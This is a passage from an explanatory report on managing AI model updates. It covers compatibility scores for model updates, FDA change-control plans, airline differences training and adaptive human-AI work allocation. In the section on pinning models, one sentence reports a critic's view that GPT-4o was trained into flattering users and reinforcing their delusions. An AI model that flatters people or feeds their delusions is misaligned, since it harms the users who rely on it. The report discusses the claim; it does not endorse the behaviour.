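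Bansal and colleagues first measured how compatible updates are without the penalty. They used three datasets to predict whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will fail to repay or a patient will die in hospital. For each, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results of 500 runs. They tried both logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network. The table gives each model's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome (such as a patient who died) above a randomly chosen person without it.

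| Prediction | Method | Old model's area | New model's area | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Failure to repay | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

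Every new model ranked cases better than its predecessor but failed on at least 24% of the cases the predecessor had got right. The highest failure rate was 60%, for logistic regression predicting deaths in hospital. A model can rank better and still fail on these cases because the area measures ranking, while *C* depends on the final yes or no. An ordinary update might well have a higher *C*, because the old models here were poor and going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than many updates.

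With the penalty, Bansal and colleagues could at first raise compatibility with little loss in performance, but pushing it close to the maximum lowered performance noticeably more. They also tried two penalties that push the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities. Both did worse on all three datasets, since the old model was less accurate and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

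### The experiment with people

Accepting trade-offs for compatibility makes sense only if incompatible updates make people do worse. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which paid online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task unaided, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. For example, it might err on every blue square and be right on everything else.

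For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's answer or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, so always accepting would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

The game had 150 rounds, and after the 75th Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule for Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, after which Marvin might, for example, err only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced new errors. Workers given the compatible update did better than they would have without any update. Those given the incompatible update did worse than if Marvin had stayed at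 80%, because they had to relearn its errors. Their results later stabilized.

The payments explain why the damage can be so large. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts 80% of its answers, all of them right, and earns 3.2 cents an object. Now suppose the new Marvin's errors all fall on objects where the old one was right, and the worker keeps accepting answers on the same objects. The worker now accepts wrong answers on 15% of all objects and right answers on 65%. Average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents, even though Marvin is five points more accurate. This is the extreme case, and the experiment didn't necessarily reach it.

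The result is convincing evidence for the mechanism, but the game differed from most office work. It penalized a wrong answer four times as heavily as it rewarded a right one, which made new errors more harmful. It also gave immediate feedback on every object, which made those errors much easier to discover. An adjuster who wrongly trusts a model may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever.

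### Compatible updates for language models

Researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024). They studied models that a developer has fitted to one task with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the underlying model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and the new combination often fails on cases that the old one got right.

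The method also trains a "compatibility adapter" for the new model, starting from the new task adapter. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the example texts, training pulls the compatibility adapter's predictions towards the new model's probabilities if it already predicts the correct token, and towards the old model's if it doesn't.

One update they tested was from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two of Meta's open-weight models. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions were ones the old model got right and the new one got wrong. That makes *C* about 86%. With the compatibility adapter, these regressions fell to 6.1% of questions, *C* rose to about 92% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have improved because the adapter combines the knowledge of both models.

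The method was much less effective when the new model was far better than the old one. Phi 1, a small model from Microsoft, solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, while its successor Phi 1.5 solved 30%. Making Phi 1.5 compatible lowered its score to 27% and removed only 2% of the regressions. Phi 1 had little worth preserving, and Echterhoff and colleagues question whether compatibility is desirable in such a case. They also left out updates that change how a model splits text into tokens, such as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

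They go further than Bansal and colleagues by counting it as a fault when the new model replaces one wrong answer with a different wrong answer. A user may have found ways to cope with the old mistake. This stricter standard seems reasonable if a clerk knows that a model always misreads a certain form and corrects it by hand, but makes less sense if nobody had noticed the mistake.

A developer could instead keep both models and send risky cases back to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested ways to identify those cases across five updates of open-weight models. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update. Their fallback is a proof of concept that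 requires the old model to remain available and access to the models' internal workings, which closed commercial models don't provide.

Little public evidence suggests that commercial providers train for compatibility. Sheng and Lu wrote in August 2026 that developers and users judge each release almost entirely by average accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic recommend a replacement for each retiring model and tell customers to test it on their own work, but they don't publish a compatibility score for it. Customers can't readily do the training themselves. Training with MUSCLE requires the models' probabilities and weights, and OpenAI is closing even its ordinary fine-tuning service, which will take no new jobs from January 2027.

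They can still measure *C*, which requires only the two models' answers and a way to mark them. An organisation with several possible replacements, as Verint had, could choose the one with the highest *C* on the work it already gives to its current model, provided that replacement is accurate enough.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a way to keep a model fixed while still allowing improvements. In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a significant change. If the device contains AI, the maker could have to apply again each time it retrains the model.

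A predetermined change control plan lets a device's maker get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The guidance covers the FDA's main routes to market, from the route for devices similar to one already on sale to full premarket approval.

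The maker has to set the standard before it sees the new model. In FDA slides on a companion draft for all medical devices, the tests that support each change include acceptance criteria set in advance. The FDA Group, a consultancy, also lists plans for informing and training users, and for monitoring the device after the update. So a plan can address the doctor's problem as well as the model's accuracy.

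A hypothetical program marks possible fractures on adult X-rays. Its maker might plan to retrain it each year on images from more hospitals, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images. The maker could also require a *C* of 98%, so that the new version is still right in most of the cases where radiologists had learned to trust the program. Extending the program to children would need a new review, since The FDA Group lists new patient populations among the changes that don't suit a plan.

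According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's draft guidance for all devices asks that a plan include "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify and validate. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as the consultancy StarFish Medical points out in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

Agreeing on model changes with a regulator in advance works best when the device maker also controls the model. A maker that builds on a commercial language model can't describe the provider's next release, because it doesn't know what will change. It could pin the present version and plan how to test a successor, but it would still have to switch when the provider retires the pinned version. An insurer or a bank could use the same method without a regulator, by agreeing in advance which changes its staff may adopt and on what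 evidence.

### What freezing gives up

The main objection is that a fixed model never improves. If the office pins Model 1 and turns down Model 3, it gets 12 fewer claims right each month, and its staff keep spending 100 hours a month on unusual claims. Over a three-month delay, that adds up to 36 fewer correct decisions and 300 hours of staff time. But keeping Model 1 is clearly better than switching to Model 2, because no division of the work with Model 2 gets as many claims right as the old division did with Model 1.

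Pinning a model keeps its faults as well as its strengths. VentureBeat reported that, during the campaign to save GPT-4o, one critic argued that training had made the model prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He saw users' attachment to it as evidence of the problem. Whether or not he was right about GPT-4o, people can come to depend on something a model does badly. The compatibility score handles this better than pinning because it counts only the old model's correct answers, so the developer can fix the faults.

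Supporters of pinning can reply that an organisation can still adopt improvements on dates that suit it, after running the new model through a gate and preparing its staff. That answers most of the objection as long as the old and new models overlap for long enough. They often do, if the organisation starts testing when a successor appears instead of waiting for a retirement notice. For example, the date in GPT-5.1's name, 13 November 2025, is almost thirteen months before access to GPT-5 ends. The schedule also needs an exception so that the organisation can immediately replace a model with an urgent fault, such as leaking customers' data.

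Putting off every update until the last moment makes the eventual change larger. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, so a customer who pins GPT-4o until January 2027 and then follows that advice will skip the whole GPT-5 line. Staff who had learned one model's behavior over more than two years would then face several generations of change in a single day.

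## Training people on the differences, as airlines do

Airline pilots regularly have to fly a changed version of an aircraft they already know. The manufacturer may have lengthened it, fitted new engines or replaced the dials with screens, but most of it is familiar. Aviation regulators allow this on condition that somebody identifies each difference, grades it by how much teaching it needs, and trains and checks the pilots to match. The industry calls this differences training, and it covers only what differs between an aircraft the pilot is qualified on and a variant of it.

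Differences training avoids the choice between an old machine that people understand and a better one that they don't. It also meets one of Bansal and colleagues' objections to retraining, that often nobody can summarise what has changed, because a manufacturer has to write that summary before pilots can get credit for what they already know.

### Listing the differences

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes its method in Advisory Circular 120-53C, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025). A Flight Standardization Board is a group of FAA staff who evaluate a new or modified aircraft. The board decides whether the aircraft needs its own type rating, a permanent entry on a pilot's certificate showing that the holder has trained and passed the tests for that type. It also sets minimum standards for pilot training, checking, and currency (how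 recently a pilot must have practised). The circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another approach, but the training regulations behind it are binding.

The manufacturer names a candidate aircraft, which is the one under evaluation, and a base aircraft to compare it with. A family of aircraft can change a little with each model for decades, and if the manufacturer compared each model only with the last one, every change would look small. The FAA therefore wants a base that shows both the largest differences and the total change over the life of the design.

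The manufacturer then lists the differences in two tables. The design table goes through the aircraft's systems, and the manoeuvres table goes through what pilots do, from the inspection before the flight to emergencies. Each row records whether the difference changes how the aircraft flies, whether it changes a procedure, and the minimum levels of training and checking, on a scale from A (the least) to E. These rows come from the FAA's sample tables:

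| Table | Difference | Changes how the aircraft flies? | Changes a procedure? | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Take-off and go-around guidance bars start at 12° instead of 8° | No | No | A | A |
| Design | New audio system | No | Yes | B | A |
| Design | Pilots tune the radios through a different unit | No | Yes | C | A |
| Manoeuvres | Outside inspection now includes a tailskid | No | Yes | A | A |
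| Manoeuvres | Optional autopilot saturation alert | No | Yes | B | B |
| Manoeuvres | Optional use of automatic throttles on take-off | No | Yes | C | C |
| Manoeuvres | Speedbrake with variable positions | Yes | Yes | D | D |

A difference gets no level at all if it affects neither flight safety nor what a pilot must know or be able to do.

The board condenses these tables into a master table, with one cell for each move from one aircraft to another. Each cell lists the highest training level and the highest checking level from the detailed tables, in that order, so C/B means level C training and a level B check.

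The master table sets separate requirements for each direction of a move between two aircraft. In the FAA's sample, which uses placeholder letters instead of real aircraft, moving from X to Y requires A/B, which means a pilot can learn the differences from a bulletin but has to pass a check. Moving from Y to X requires B/A, which means a pilot needs a lesson but no immediate check. The move from X to Z is graded C/B, but the return is marked "not evaluated", so an airline can't work out the requirements for one direction from those for the other.

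The FAA doesn't explain the asymmetry, but a difference in alerts could cause one. Suppose Y has an alert that warns the crew when the autopilot is running out of control authority, and X doesn't. A pilot moving from X to Y has to learn what the alert means, which a short lesson can cover. A pilot moving from Y to X has to notice the problem without the alert, perhaps after years of relying on it, and may need practice in a simulator.

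Using the highest level means that one difference at level B and thirty differences at level B are both rated B, although thirty are much harder to remember. The board therefore also has to consider the differences together, and may conclude that they need more training as a group than any of them would alone.

Each airline then adapts the requirements to its own fleet, and its FAA inspector approves the result. An airline may use a more demanding training method than the table requires, but it can't rely only on a less demanding one. If the airline modifies an aircraft in a way that affects what pilots need to know or do to operate it safely, it has to describe the difference, analyse its effects and propose training.

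### Five levels of training

Level A is self-instruction. The airline sends pilots a bulletin or a revised manual page and assumes they will read, understand and follow it. One of the FAA's examples is a new engine mount that lets pilots feel more vibration during descent.

At level B, pilots must learn the differences from a lecture, a video or a computer course. This suits a system that works much like the old one but needs some explanation, such as the new audio system.

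Level C requires practice on a device that reproduces the system. For example, pilots who have to tune the radios through a different unit learn by operating a replica or an interactive simulation of it. They can practise that task without flying a whole manoeuvre in real time.

Level D covers differences that pilots can learn only while flying, because they have to combine several skills at once. The variable speedbrake affects how the aircraft behaves in every phase of flight, so pilots train on a device that has accurate controls and responds like the aircraft.

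Level E requires a full flight simulator of one of the two highest grades, or the aircraft itself. The reason is usually a large difference in handling, but it can also be a difference in equipment. The FAA's examples include a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's view through the windscreen.

Level A is the cheapest of the five, so manufacturers and airlines have the most reason to want it. The FAA allows it only in a few situations. Pilots may have already shown that they understand an earlier version of the system, as with an updated engine. The difference may be obvious as soon as a pilot sees it, such as a relocated radio panel or a temperature limit printed on a placard. Or the change may have little or no effect on procedures, and not reduce safety even if the pilot never reads the bulletin or forgets it.

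That last condition requires a training department to suppose that the bulletin has failed and ask what would happen on the flight, whereas it would normally ask whether the bulletin is accurate and clear. New lights that illuminate the airline's logo easily meet the condition, since their use is optional. A new speed for climbing away after an engine failure would not meet it, however well written the bulletin was, because a pilot who reverted to the old speed could lose control at low altitude.

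Assigning these levels takes a lot of judgement. In one row of the FAA's sample, pilots may no longer take off with the first flap setting on the candidate aircraft, and the sample gives this change level A for both training and checking. A pilot who forgot the change could try to take off in an uncertified configuration. Level A is defensible only if something else, such as a checklist or the take-off calculation, would catch the mistake.

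### Checks and type ratings

The board grades checking on a separate scale. Level A requires no check at the time of training, although the pilot's later routine checks should include the differences. At level B, the pilot takes an oral or written test or a computer self-test on the system concerned. A level C check takes place on a training device and covers particular systems or manoeuvres. At level D, the pilot normally takes a full proficiency check on the base aircraft and a partial one on the other, in a realistic flight that covers all the relevant differences. Level E normally requires a full check in a high-grade simulator or the aircraft.

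It makes sense to keep the two scales separate, because one depends on how hard a difference is to learn and the other on how much it matters that a particular pilot has learned it. The radio unit in the sample needs hands-on training but no immediate check, perhaps because a pilot who struggled with it would notice straight away. A simple rule could be taught in a bulletin and still justify a test if breaking it would be dangerous.

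Two variants approved under the same type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design, share a type rating if the differences need no more than level D training. An aircraft with level E differences normally gets a separate rating, although equipment such as a head-up display may need level E training without making the aircraft a new type for the pilot. If a manufacturer's two aircraft have different type certificates, each has its own rating, but the FAA may treat the ratings as common, so a pilot with one can obtain the other through differences training and a shortened check.

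European regulators set the limit at the same level but handle licences differently. They list both aircraft as a single entry on the licence whenever the differences stay within level D, regardless of their type certificates, according to a white paper on cross-crew qualification by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

### Setting the level by testing pilots

A manufacturer proposes the levels, but for most significant changes the board tests the proposal on pilots. It can settle the matter by analysis alone if a change doesn't affect handling and needs only level A or B training. Typical examples are a higher maximum weight, a minor upgrade to the electronics, or the conversion of a passenger aircraft to carry cargo. Otherwise the board chooses from six tests:

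| Test | What it examines | If the pilots succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Whether pilots qualified on the base aircraft can already fly the candidate | Level A or B | A and B are ruled out, and T2 and T3 usually follow |
| T2 | Whether the candidate handles enough like the base aircraft | Level B, C or D remains possible, and T3 follows | Level E, a separate type rating and T5 |
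| T3 | Whether the proposed differences course works | The board confirms level B, C or D | The manufacturer revises the course and tries again, or the aircraft goes to level E and T5 |
| T4 | Whether a looser currency rule would be as safe | The looser rule applies | The existing rule stays |
| T5 | Whether the full course for a new or level E aircraft works | The board recommends the course and the rating | The manufacturer revises the course and tries again |
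| T6 | Whether take-offs and landings in one aircraft can count for the other | Pilots get full or partial credit | Pilots don't get the proposed credit |

The pilots in T2 have experience of the base aircraft and no training on the candidate. They fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft, then repeat them in the candidate, and the board judges both their performance and how much harder the candidate was to fly. A safety pilot can read checklists and set up systems but can't help with the handling. The method's best feature is that the grade depends on what people can do with the new machine, not just on how similar it looks to an engineer. If the pilots fail, the results may still show that the two aircraft have enough in common to justify a shortened course for the new rating.

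In T3 the pilots take the proposed course and then a check. After that they fly realistic trips, with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control, because a check covers only a small part of what a pilot has to do. The board looks for errors that the differences might cause, including errors by pilots who fly both aircraft.

A manufacturer whose course fails T3 at level C can improve it and try again at C or D, and one whose course fails at D can try again at D or accept E. A lower level is normally possible only if something substantial has changed, such as the aircraft's design or the training technology.

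The manufacturer proposes the base aircraft, the tests, the criteria and how to interpret each possible result, and it has a commercial interest in a low level. The FAA decides whether to accept each proposal, and the two sides have to agree on the criteria before anybody flies, so neither can change them afterwards.

The number of test pilots is also set by agreement, and a small group can easily miss a problem. Suppose one line pilot in five would mishandle a manoeuvre. Four randomly chosen pilots would all get it right 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and twelve would do so only 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

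For airliners with 30 or more seats, the test group must now include pilots from American and foreign airlines with varying levels of experience. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* links that requirement to lessons from the reapproval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA also asks manufacturers to tell the board about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, and to justify their assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a failure. Without that information, the board could leave a dangerous difference out of the tables.

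### Flying two aircraft in the same month

Differences training qualifies a pilot on a second aircraft. Many airlines then want the pilot to keep flying both, which the industry calls mixed-fleet flying. The two aircraft don't have to be similar. IATA points out that a pilot could fly a small turboprop one day and a Boeing 747 the next, but would have to meet every requirement for each type separately, which at least doubles the training, checks and practice.

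This is practical when the aircraft are similar, because training and checks on one can count towards the other. According to IATA's white paper, which relies heavily on material from Airbus, differences-based courses take 40 to 90% less time than a full type-rating course. Regular training and checks can alternate between the two aircraft, and the pilot may need as few as four supervised flights on the second aircraft before flying it normally.

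Take-offs and landings can count for both aircraft too. American airline pilots must make three of each within 90 days, so a pilot who flies two unrelated types needs six of each. With full credit, three of each are enough. In T6, the FAA's test for this credit, pilots who haven't trained on the candidate aircraft fly at least three take-offs and landings in it by hand. Only aircraft of the same make can qualify for these credits.

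However, landing one aircraft regularly does little to keep a pilot in practice for emergencies in the other. The board can therefore set a separate time limit for practising a manoeuvre that several checks in a row might otherwise leave out. The limit is typically six months for a critical emergency procedure that differs between the two aircraft, such as the response to an engine failure.

Airlines want common cockpits mainly to save money. Crews are a large part of an airline's operating costs, and pilots who can fly either of two aircraft are easier to schedule, so the airline needs fewer pilots in reserve. When Airbus launched the A320 in 1983, it was already planning for the later A330 and A340. It gave all three similar cockpits and used computers in the flight controls to make aircraft of very different sizes respond alike.

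The benefit depends on the airline. In the mid-1990s, Learmount and Phelan found in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?* that Cathay Pacific had 55 complete crews qualified on both the A330 and the A340 and was pleased with the arrangement. Lufthansa had dropped a similar plan for the A320 and A340 because each fleet had become so large that sharing pilots would no longer make scheduling easier. Pilots also have to keep up with the manuals for each extra variant. British Airways had used one technical manual for its Boeing 757s and 767s, but the differences had grown so much that it was splitting the manual in two.

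European rules of the time also required new captains and first officers to gain a minimum amount of experience on one aircraft type before training to fly more than one.

### Habits from one aircraft in another

Negative transfer happens when a habit from one machine causes an error on another. Most people have experienced it on an unfamiliar keyboard, when a finger goes to where a key was on their old one. Training doesn't necessarily protect pilots from this. Aviation Week's *Negative Habit Transfer, Part 1* says that the more ingrained a movement is, the more it can interfere.

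The risk is greatest when two aircraft present the pilot with similar displays and situations, and call for similar actions that have different consequences. A pilot who moves to a nearly identical cockpit has very few reminders of the change, whereas a completely different cockpit would provide them constantly. The international pilots' association similarly complained to Learmount and Phelan that subtle changes can be the most confusing.

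Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* gives an example. A group of pilots routinely flew six Gulfstream III jets. On five of them, the indicator that shows whether the aircraft is above or below its glide path was on the left of the display instead of in the standard position on the right. Four of those five also had an indicator on the right, but it showed whether the aircraft was flying too fast or too slowly. On those four, a pilot who glanced at the standard position could mistake the speed reading for the glide path.

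In *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types*, Lyall and Wickens (2005) tested how much negative transfer occurs between two airliner types from the same manufacturer. PRISM's safety briefing *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014) reprints part of the study. Lyall and Wickens set up a worst case, in which a pilot who had flown only one type for six months had to fly the other without refresher training. Approved programmes typically require a pilot to fly each type at least every three months, so the gap was about twice the usual limit. They also focused on the unusual situations where their analysis of the differences had predicted trouble, such as engine failures and missed approaches (when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away).

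The researchers found a few cases of negative transfer, and more after the longer gap, but not many for the number of skills and procedures they sampled. They concluded that pilots could quite feasibly fly both types. The result is reassuring because the researchers looked where errors were most likely. They also avoided the usual statistical conventions, which they said would have hidden many of the differences. That was sensible in a safety study, where overlooking a real problem is usually worse than investigating a false one. But the two types were very similar, so the result is weak evidence about pilots who alternate between less similar aircraft.

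Lyall and Wickens mainly recommended changing the procedures so that there would be less to train. The two aircraft types had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which led to different procedures for missed approaches. They believed that making these the same would remove most of the variation they had seen in the manoeuvres. They gave similar advice about the limits for crosswinds, for take-offs in icy conditions, and for the height at which pilots disconnect the autopilot. An airline can often make such changes without altering the aircraft, and pilots then have fewer differences to remember.

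Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, described a way to find such problems in advance for the Boeing 767-400 and 777. Possible problems that might seriously affect a pilot's performance went on to further testing, which included a study that followed pilots over time using video recordings. Minor ones went to the people designing the procedures and training.

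Later research questioned whether a list of differences can describe what changes for a crew. Soo, Mavin and Roth (2016), in *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, observed pilots who flew one aircraft type with two flight-deck layouts. They treated the pilots and their instruments as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that remembers, calculates and decides. In their analysis, the two layouts produced two different systems, even though the pilots and the aircraft type were the same. They contrasted this with the authorities' assumption that pilots may switch between layouts once they have had the relevant training.

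Observation of this kind can show how a crew organises its work, but not how often the change leads to errors, so it doesn't contradict Lyall and Wickens. It also exposes a weakness in the differences tables, which divide an aircraft into rows. A new screen might add only one row to the design table but change where both pilots look, what they say to each other and which of them notices a mistake. Of the FAA's tests, the realistic trips in T3 are the most likely to reveal this. An accident to an ATR 72-600 suggests that the training can fall short even when the two aircraft are closely related. According to Travel Radar's *Mixed Fleet Flying (MFF)*, the accident report recommended stronger training for pilots moving from the older ATR 72, whose instruments and automatic modes differ.

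Switching between aircraft can also weaken a pilot's sense of what is normal. In March 2009 an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board ran off the end of the runway at Melbourne before it got into the air. The first officer had typed a weight of 262.9 tonnes into the take-off computer instead of 362.9, which made the calculated speeds and engine power far too low, and the crew's checks hadn't caught the error. Australian investigators found that mixed-fleet flying seemed to make it harder for crews to develop a rule of thumb for take-off figures, because a number that is reasonable for one variant may be wrong for another. The guidance on mixed-fleet flying hadn't addressed how crews should learn what figures to expect.

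### The safety case for common cockpits

Supporters of commonality can accept all this and still argue that commonality makes flying safer. Pilots change aircraft during their careers whether or not they fly two at once, and standard layouts and procedures make it less likely that habits from one aircraft will cause errors in another. An extract from Frank Hawkins's *Human Factors in Flight*, included in PRISM's briefing, applies the same reasoning to cabin crew. In thick smoke nobody can see the emergency equipment, so keeping it in the same place on every aircraft may matter more than finding the best place for it.

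The accident record supports this case only weakly. Boeing told Learmount and Phelan there was no evidence that pilots moving between types had ever caused a serious accident. But Boeing had an interest in that conclusion, few airlines were then mixing fleets as Cathay was, and the Melbourne accident came later.

Two aircraft that are similar in normal flight can also seem more alike than they are. Hans-Ulrich Raulf of the German pilots' association, who was helping to draft the European rules, warned against concentrating on the similarities. Boeing was planning new 747s with a flight deck like the 777's, but he pointed out that flying a 747 with failing hydraulics is radically different from flying a 777 whose flight-control computers have dropped into a reduced mode. Hawkins likewise expected little trouble in routine operation and more in emergencies, when pilots have the least time to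 remember which aircraft they are in.

*The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989) warned that the wish to keep a shared rating can also delay new technology, including technology that would make flying safer. A manufacturer with a better warning system has to weigh its benefits against the cost of a higher training level for every airline that buys the aircraft. If it leaves the system out, pilots have fewer differences to learn but fly without the added protection.

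## Letting the division change during the work

Testing, pinning and differences training all lead to a division of work that stays fixed until the next change. Another view is that the division should never be fixed. Software or a person would assign each case as it arrives, based on how well the model and the staff are doing at the time. A new model would then be one more change in conditions, like a rush of claims or a tired adjuster. When Model 2 replaced Model 1, the insurer would not have needed to call a review. As errors on routine claims came in, some of those claims would have shifted to the staff.

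Researchers distinguish adaptive allocation, in which the system changes the division of work during operation, from adaptable allocation, in which the person changes it.

### What sets off a change

In the 1970s, the engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive allocation, in which a computer takes over some of a person's tasks when the person has too many. Much of the later research concerned aircraft, including *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a progress report for the US Navy. By 1996, the psychologist Mark Scerbo was treating the choice of trigger, the condition that makes the system move a task between person and computer, as an important open question.

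One possible trigger for changing the division is workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, so the system should also hand work back during quiet periods. People with too little to do lose attention and stop following the situation. The system can also take over a task when the person's performance falls below a standard. A critical event, such as an engine failure, can trigger a change regardless of how well the person is coping. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu used either performance or heart rate as the trigger and moved either all or part of a function.

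Most of these triggers measure the person. A heart-rate monitor, for example, would reflect a change of model only if the new model's errors had made someone's work harder. A system meant to adapt to model changes has to track the model's own results. Early designers could largely skip this because an autopilot seldom changed between flights.

Early research offers evidence that moving work back and forth between people and machines helps people notice when a machine is failing. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch for failures in an automated engine-monitoring task during a flight simulation, while also doing a tracking task and managing the fuel. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone got the engine task back for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session.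 In another, only participants who had been missing too many failures got it back. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that all the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, but both adaptive groups detected significantly more after the 10 minutes of human control. Somebody also has to notice when a model update is bad, so an office might benefit from having staff decide a few of the claims assigned to the model each week. One adaptive group got its 10 minutes at a time fixed in advance, so the experiment supports occasionally handing work back to people more strongly than it supports measuring them to find the right moment.

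### Sending each case to whoever should do better

In machine learning, the modern form of adaptive allocation is called learning to defer. Software estimates how costly the model's mistakes and the person's mistakes are likely to be on each case, and passes the case to the person if the model's expected loss is higher. If *x* is the case, *L*ₘ and *L*ₕ are the losses from the model's and the person's decisions, and *c* is the cost of the person's time, the rule is to defer when

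E[*L*ₘ | *x*] > E[*L*ₕ | *x*] + *c*

The software learns these estimates from past cases for which it has the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct one.

The MASAI trial, a large trial of breast cancer screening, tested a related arrangement with real patients. AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and helped them find cancers. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44.3% compared with two radiologists and no AI, with a similar rate of cancer detection. A follow-up found that screening with AI caught a higher share of cancers without more false alarms. The trial compared two ways of working, so it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital kept the arrangement but switched to a different AI.

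To see the problem in the insurer's office, suppose that a wrong decision costs €1,000 and the half-hour an adjuster spends on a claim costs €20 (both figures are invented). The staff get 5% of claims wrong, so a claim they decide has an expected cost of €50 + €20 = €70. The rule should therefore defer a claim to the staff when the model's chance of error is above 7%. Model 1 is wrong on 2% of routine claims and 30% of unusual ones, so the rule leaves the routine claims with the model and sends the unusual ones to the staff.

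Model 2 is wrong on 6% of routine claims and 3% of unusual ones. A rule fitted to Model 1 still estimates a 30% chance of error on every unusual claim, so it keeps sending those claims to the staff. A refitted rule would send every claim to Model 2, because both error rates are below 7%.

The office can do better still if the rule distinguishes more kinds of claim. Suppose that 40 of Model 2's 48 errors on routine claims fall on the 100 claims that include a handwritten letter. If the office refits the rule with that detail, the rule will send those 100 claims to the staff and leave the rest with the model.

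| Model | Deferral rule | Wrong decisions a month | Claims the staff decide | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Fitted to Model 1 | 26 | 200 | €30,000 |
| Model 2 | Still fitted to Model 1 | 58 | 200 | €62,000 |
| Model 2 | Refitted by routine and unusual | 54 | 0 | €54,000 |
| Model 2 | Refitted, with handwriting as a detail | 19 | 100 | €21,000 |

The last row is the best argument for dividing work case by case. Model 2 looked like a setback when the office could only sort claims into routine and unusual, but with a finer rule the office makes fewer mistakes than it did with Model 1 and uses half as much staff time. The second row shows the risk of relying on such a rule when the model changes. Like a fixed division, the rule contains a judgement about one model's errors, and that judgement may be harder to question because it is in fitted software instead of a written procedure.

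Refitting requires running the new model on cases with known outcomes, which a regression set can supply. The people may also need to be measured again, even if their accuracy hasn't changed. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives a calculated example in which two ways of learning leave a person with the same 68% accuracy but able to catch different AI errors. The better way to organise the work next depends on which errors the person can catch. By the same reasoning, an adjuster who worked well with Model 1 because she caught its typical mistakes may add little to Model 2.

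Combining a person and a model doesn't guarantee a better result either. The same paper cites a review of 106 experiments in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Dividing cases between the person and the model can avoid this, but only if the division is based on good estimates.

### Learning while the work goes on

A rule that keeps learning in use could correct itself after an update, but only for the kinds of claim it still assigns to the model. Assigning the model 10 unusual claims a month as a test would have cost an extra €2,300 a month with Model 1, because the expected cost of each claim would have risen from €70 to €300. The office could avoid most of that cost by having the model decide those claims in the background while the staff's decisions take effect. This method doesn't work for a robot whose actions can't be tried without consequences.

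Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *HAAS*, put a learner of this kind into a system for software engineering and manufacturing. It chooses among five modes for each small task:

- **Human-only:** the person works alone.
- **Copilot:** the person leads and the AI assists.
- **Peer:** they work in parallel and neither leads.
- **Supervised:** the AI leads and the person checks the result before using it.
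- **Autonomous:** the AI works alone.

HAAS first scores each task from 0 to 1 on repetitiveness (*r*), technical depth (*t*), creativity (*c*), ambiguity (*a*) and the need for human interaction (*h*). It combines them into an estimate of how well the task suits AI:

0.35*r* + 0.25*t* + 0.20(1 − *c*) + 0.10(1 − *a*) + 0.10(1 − *h*)

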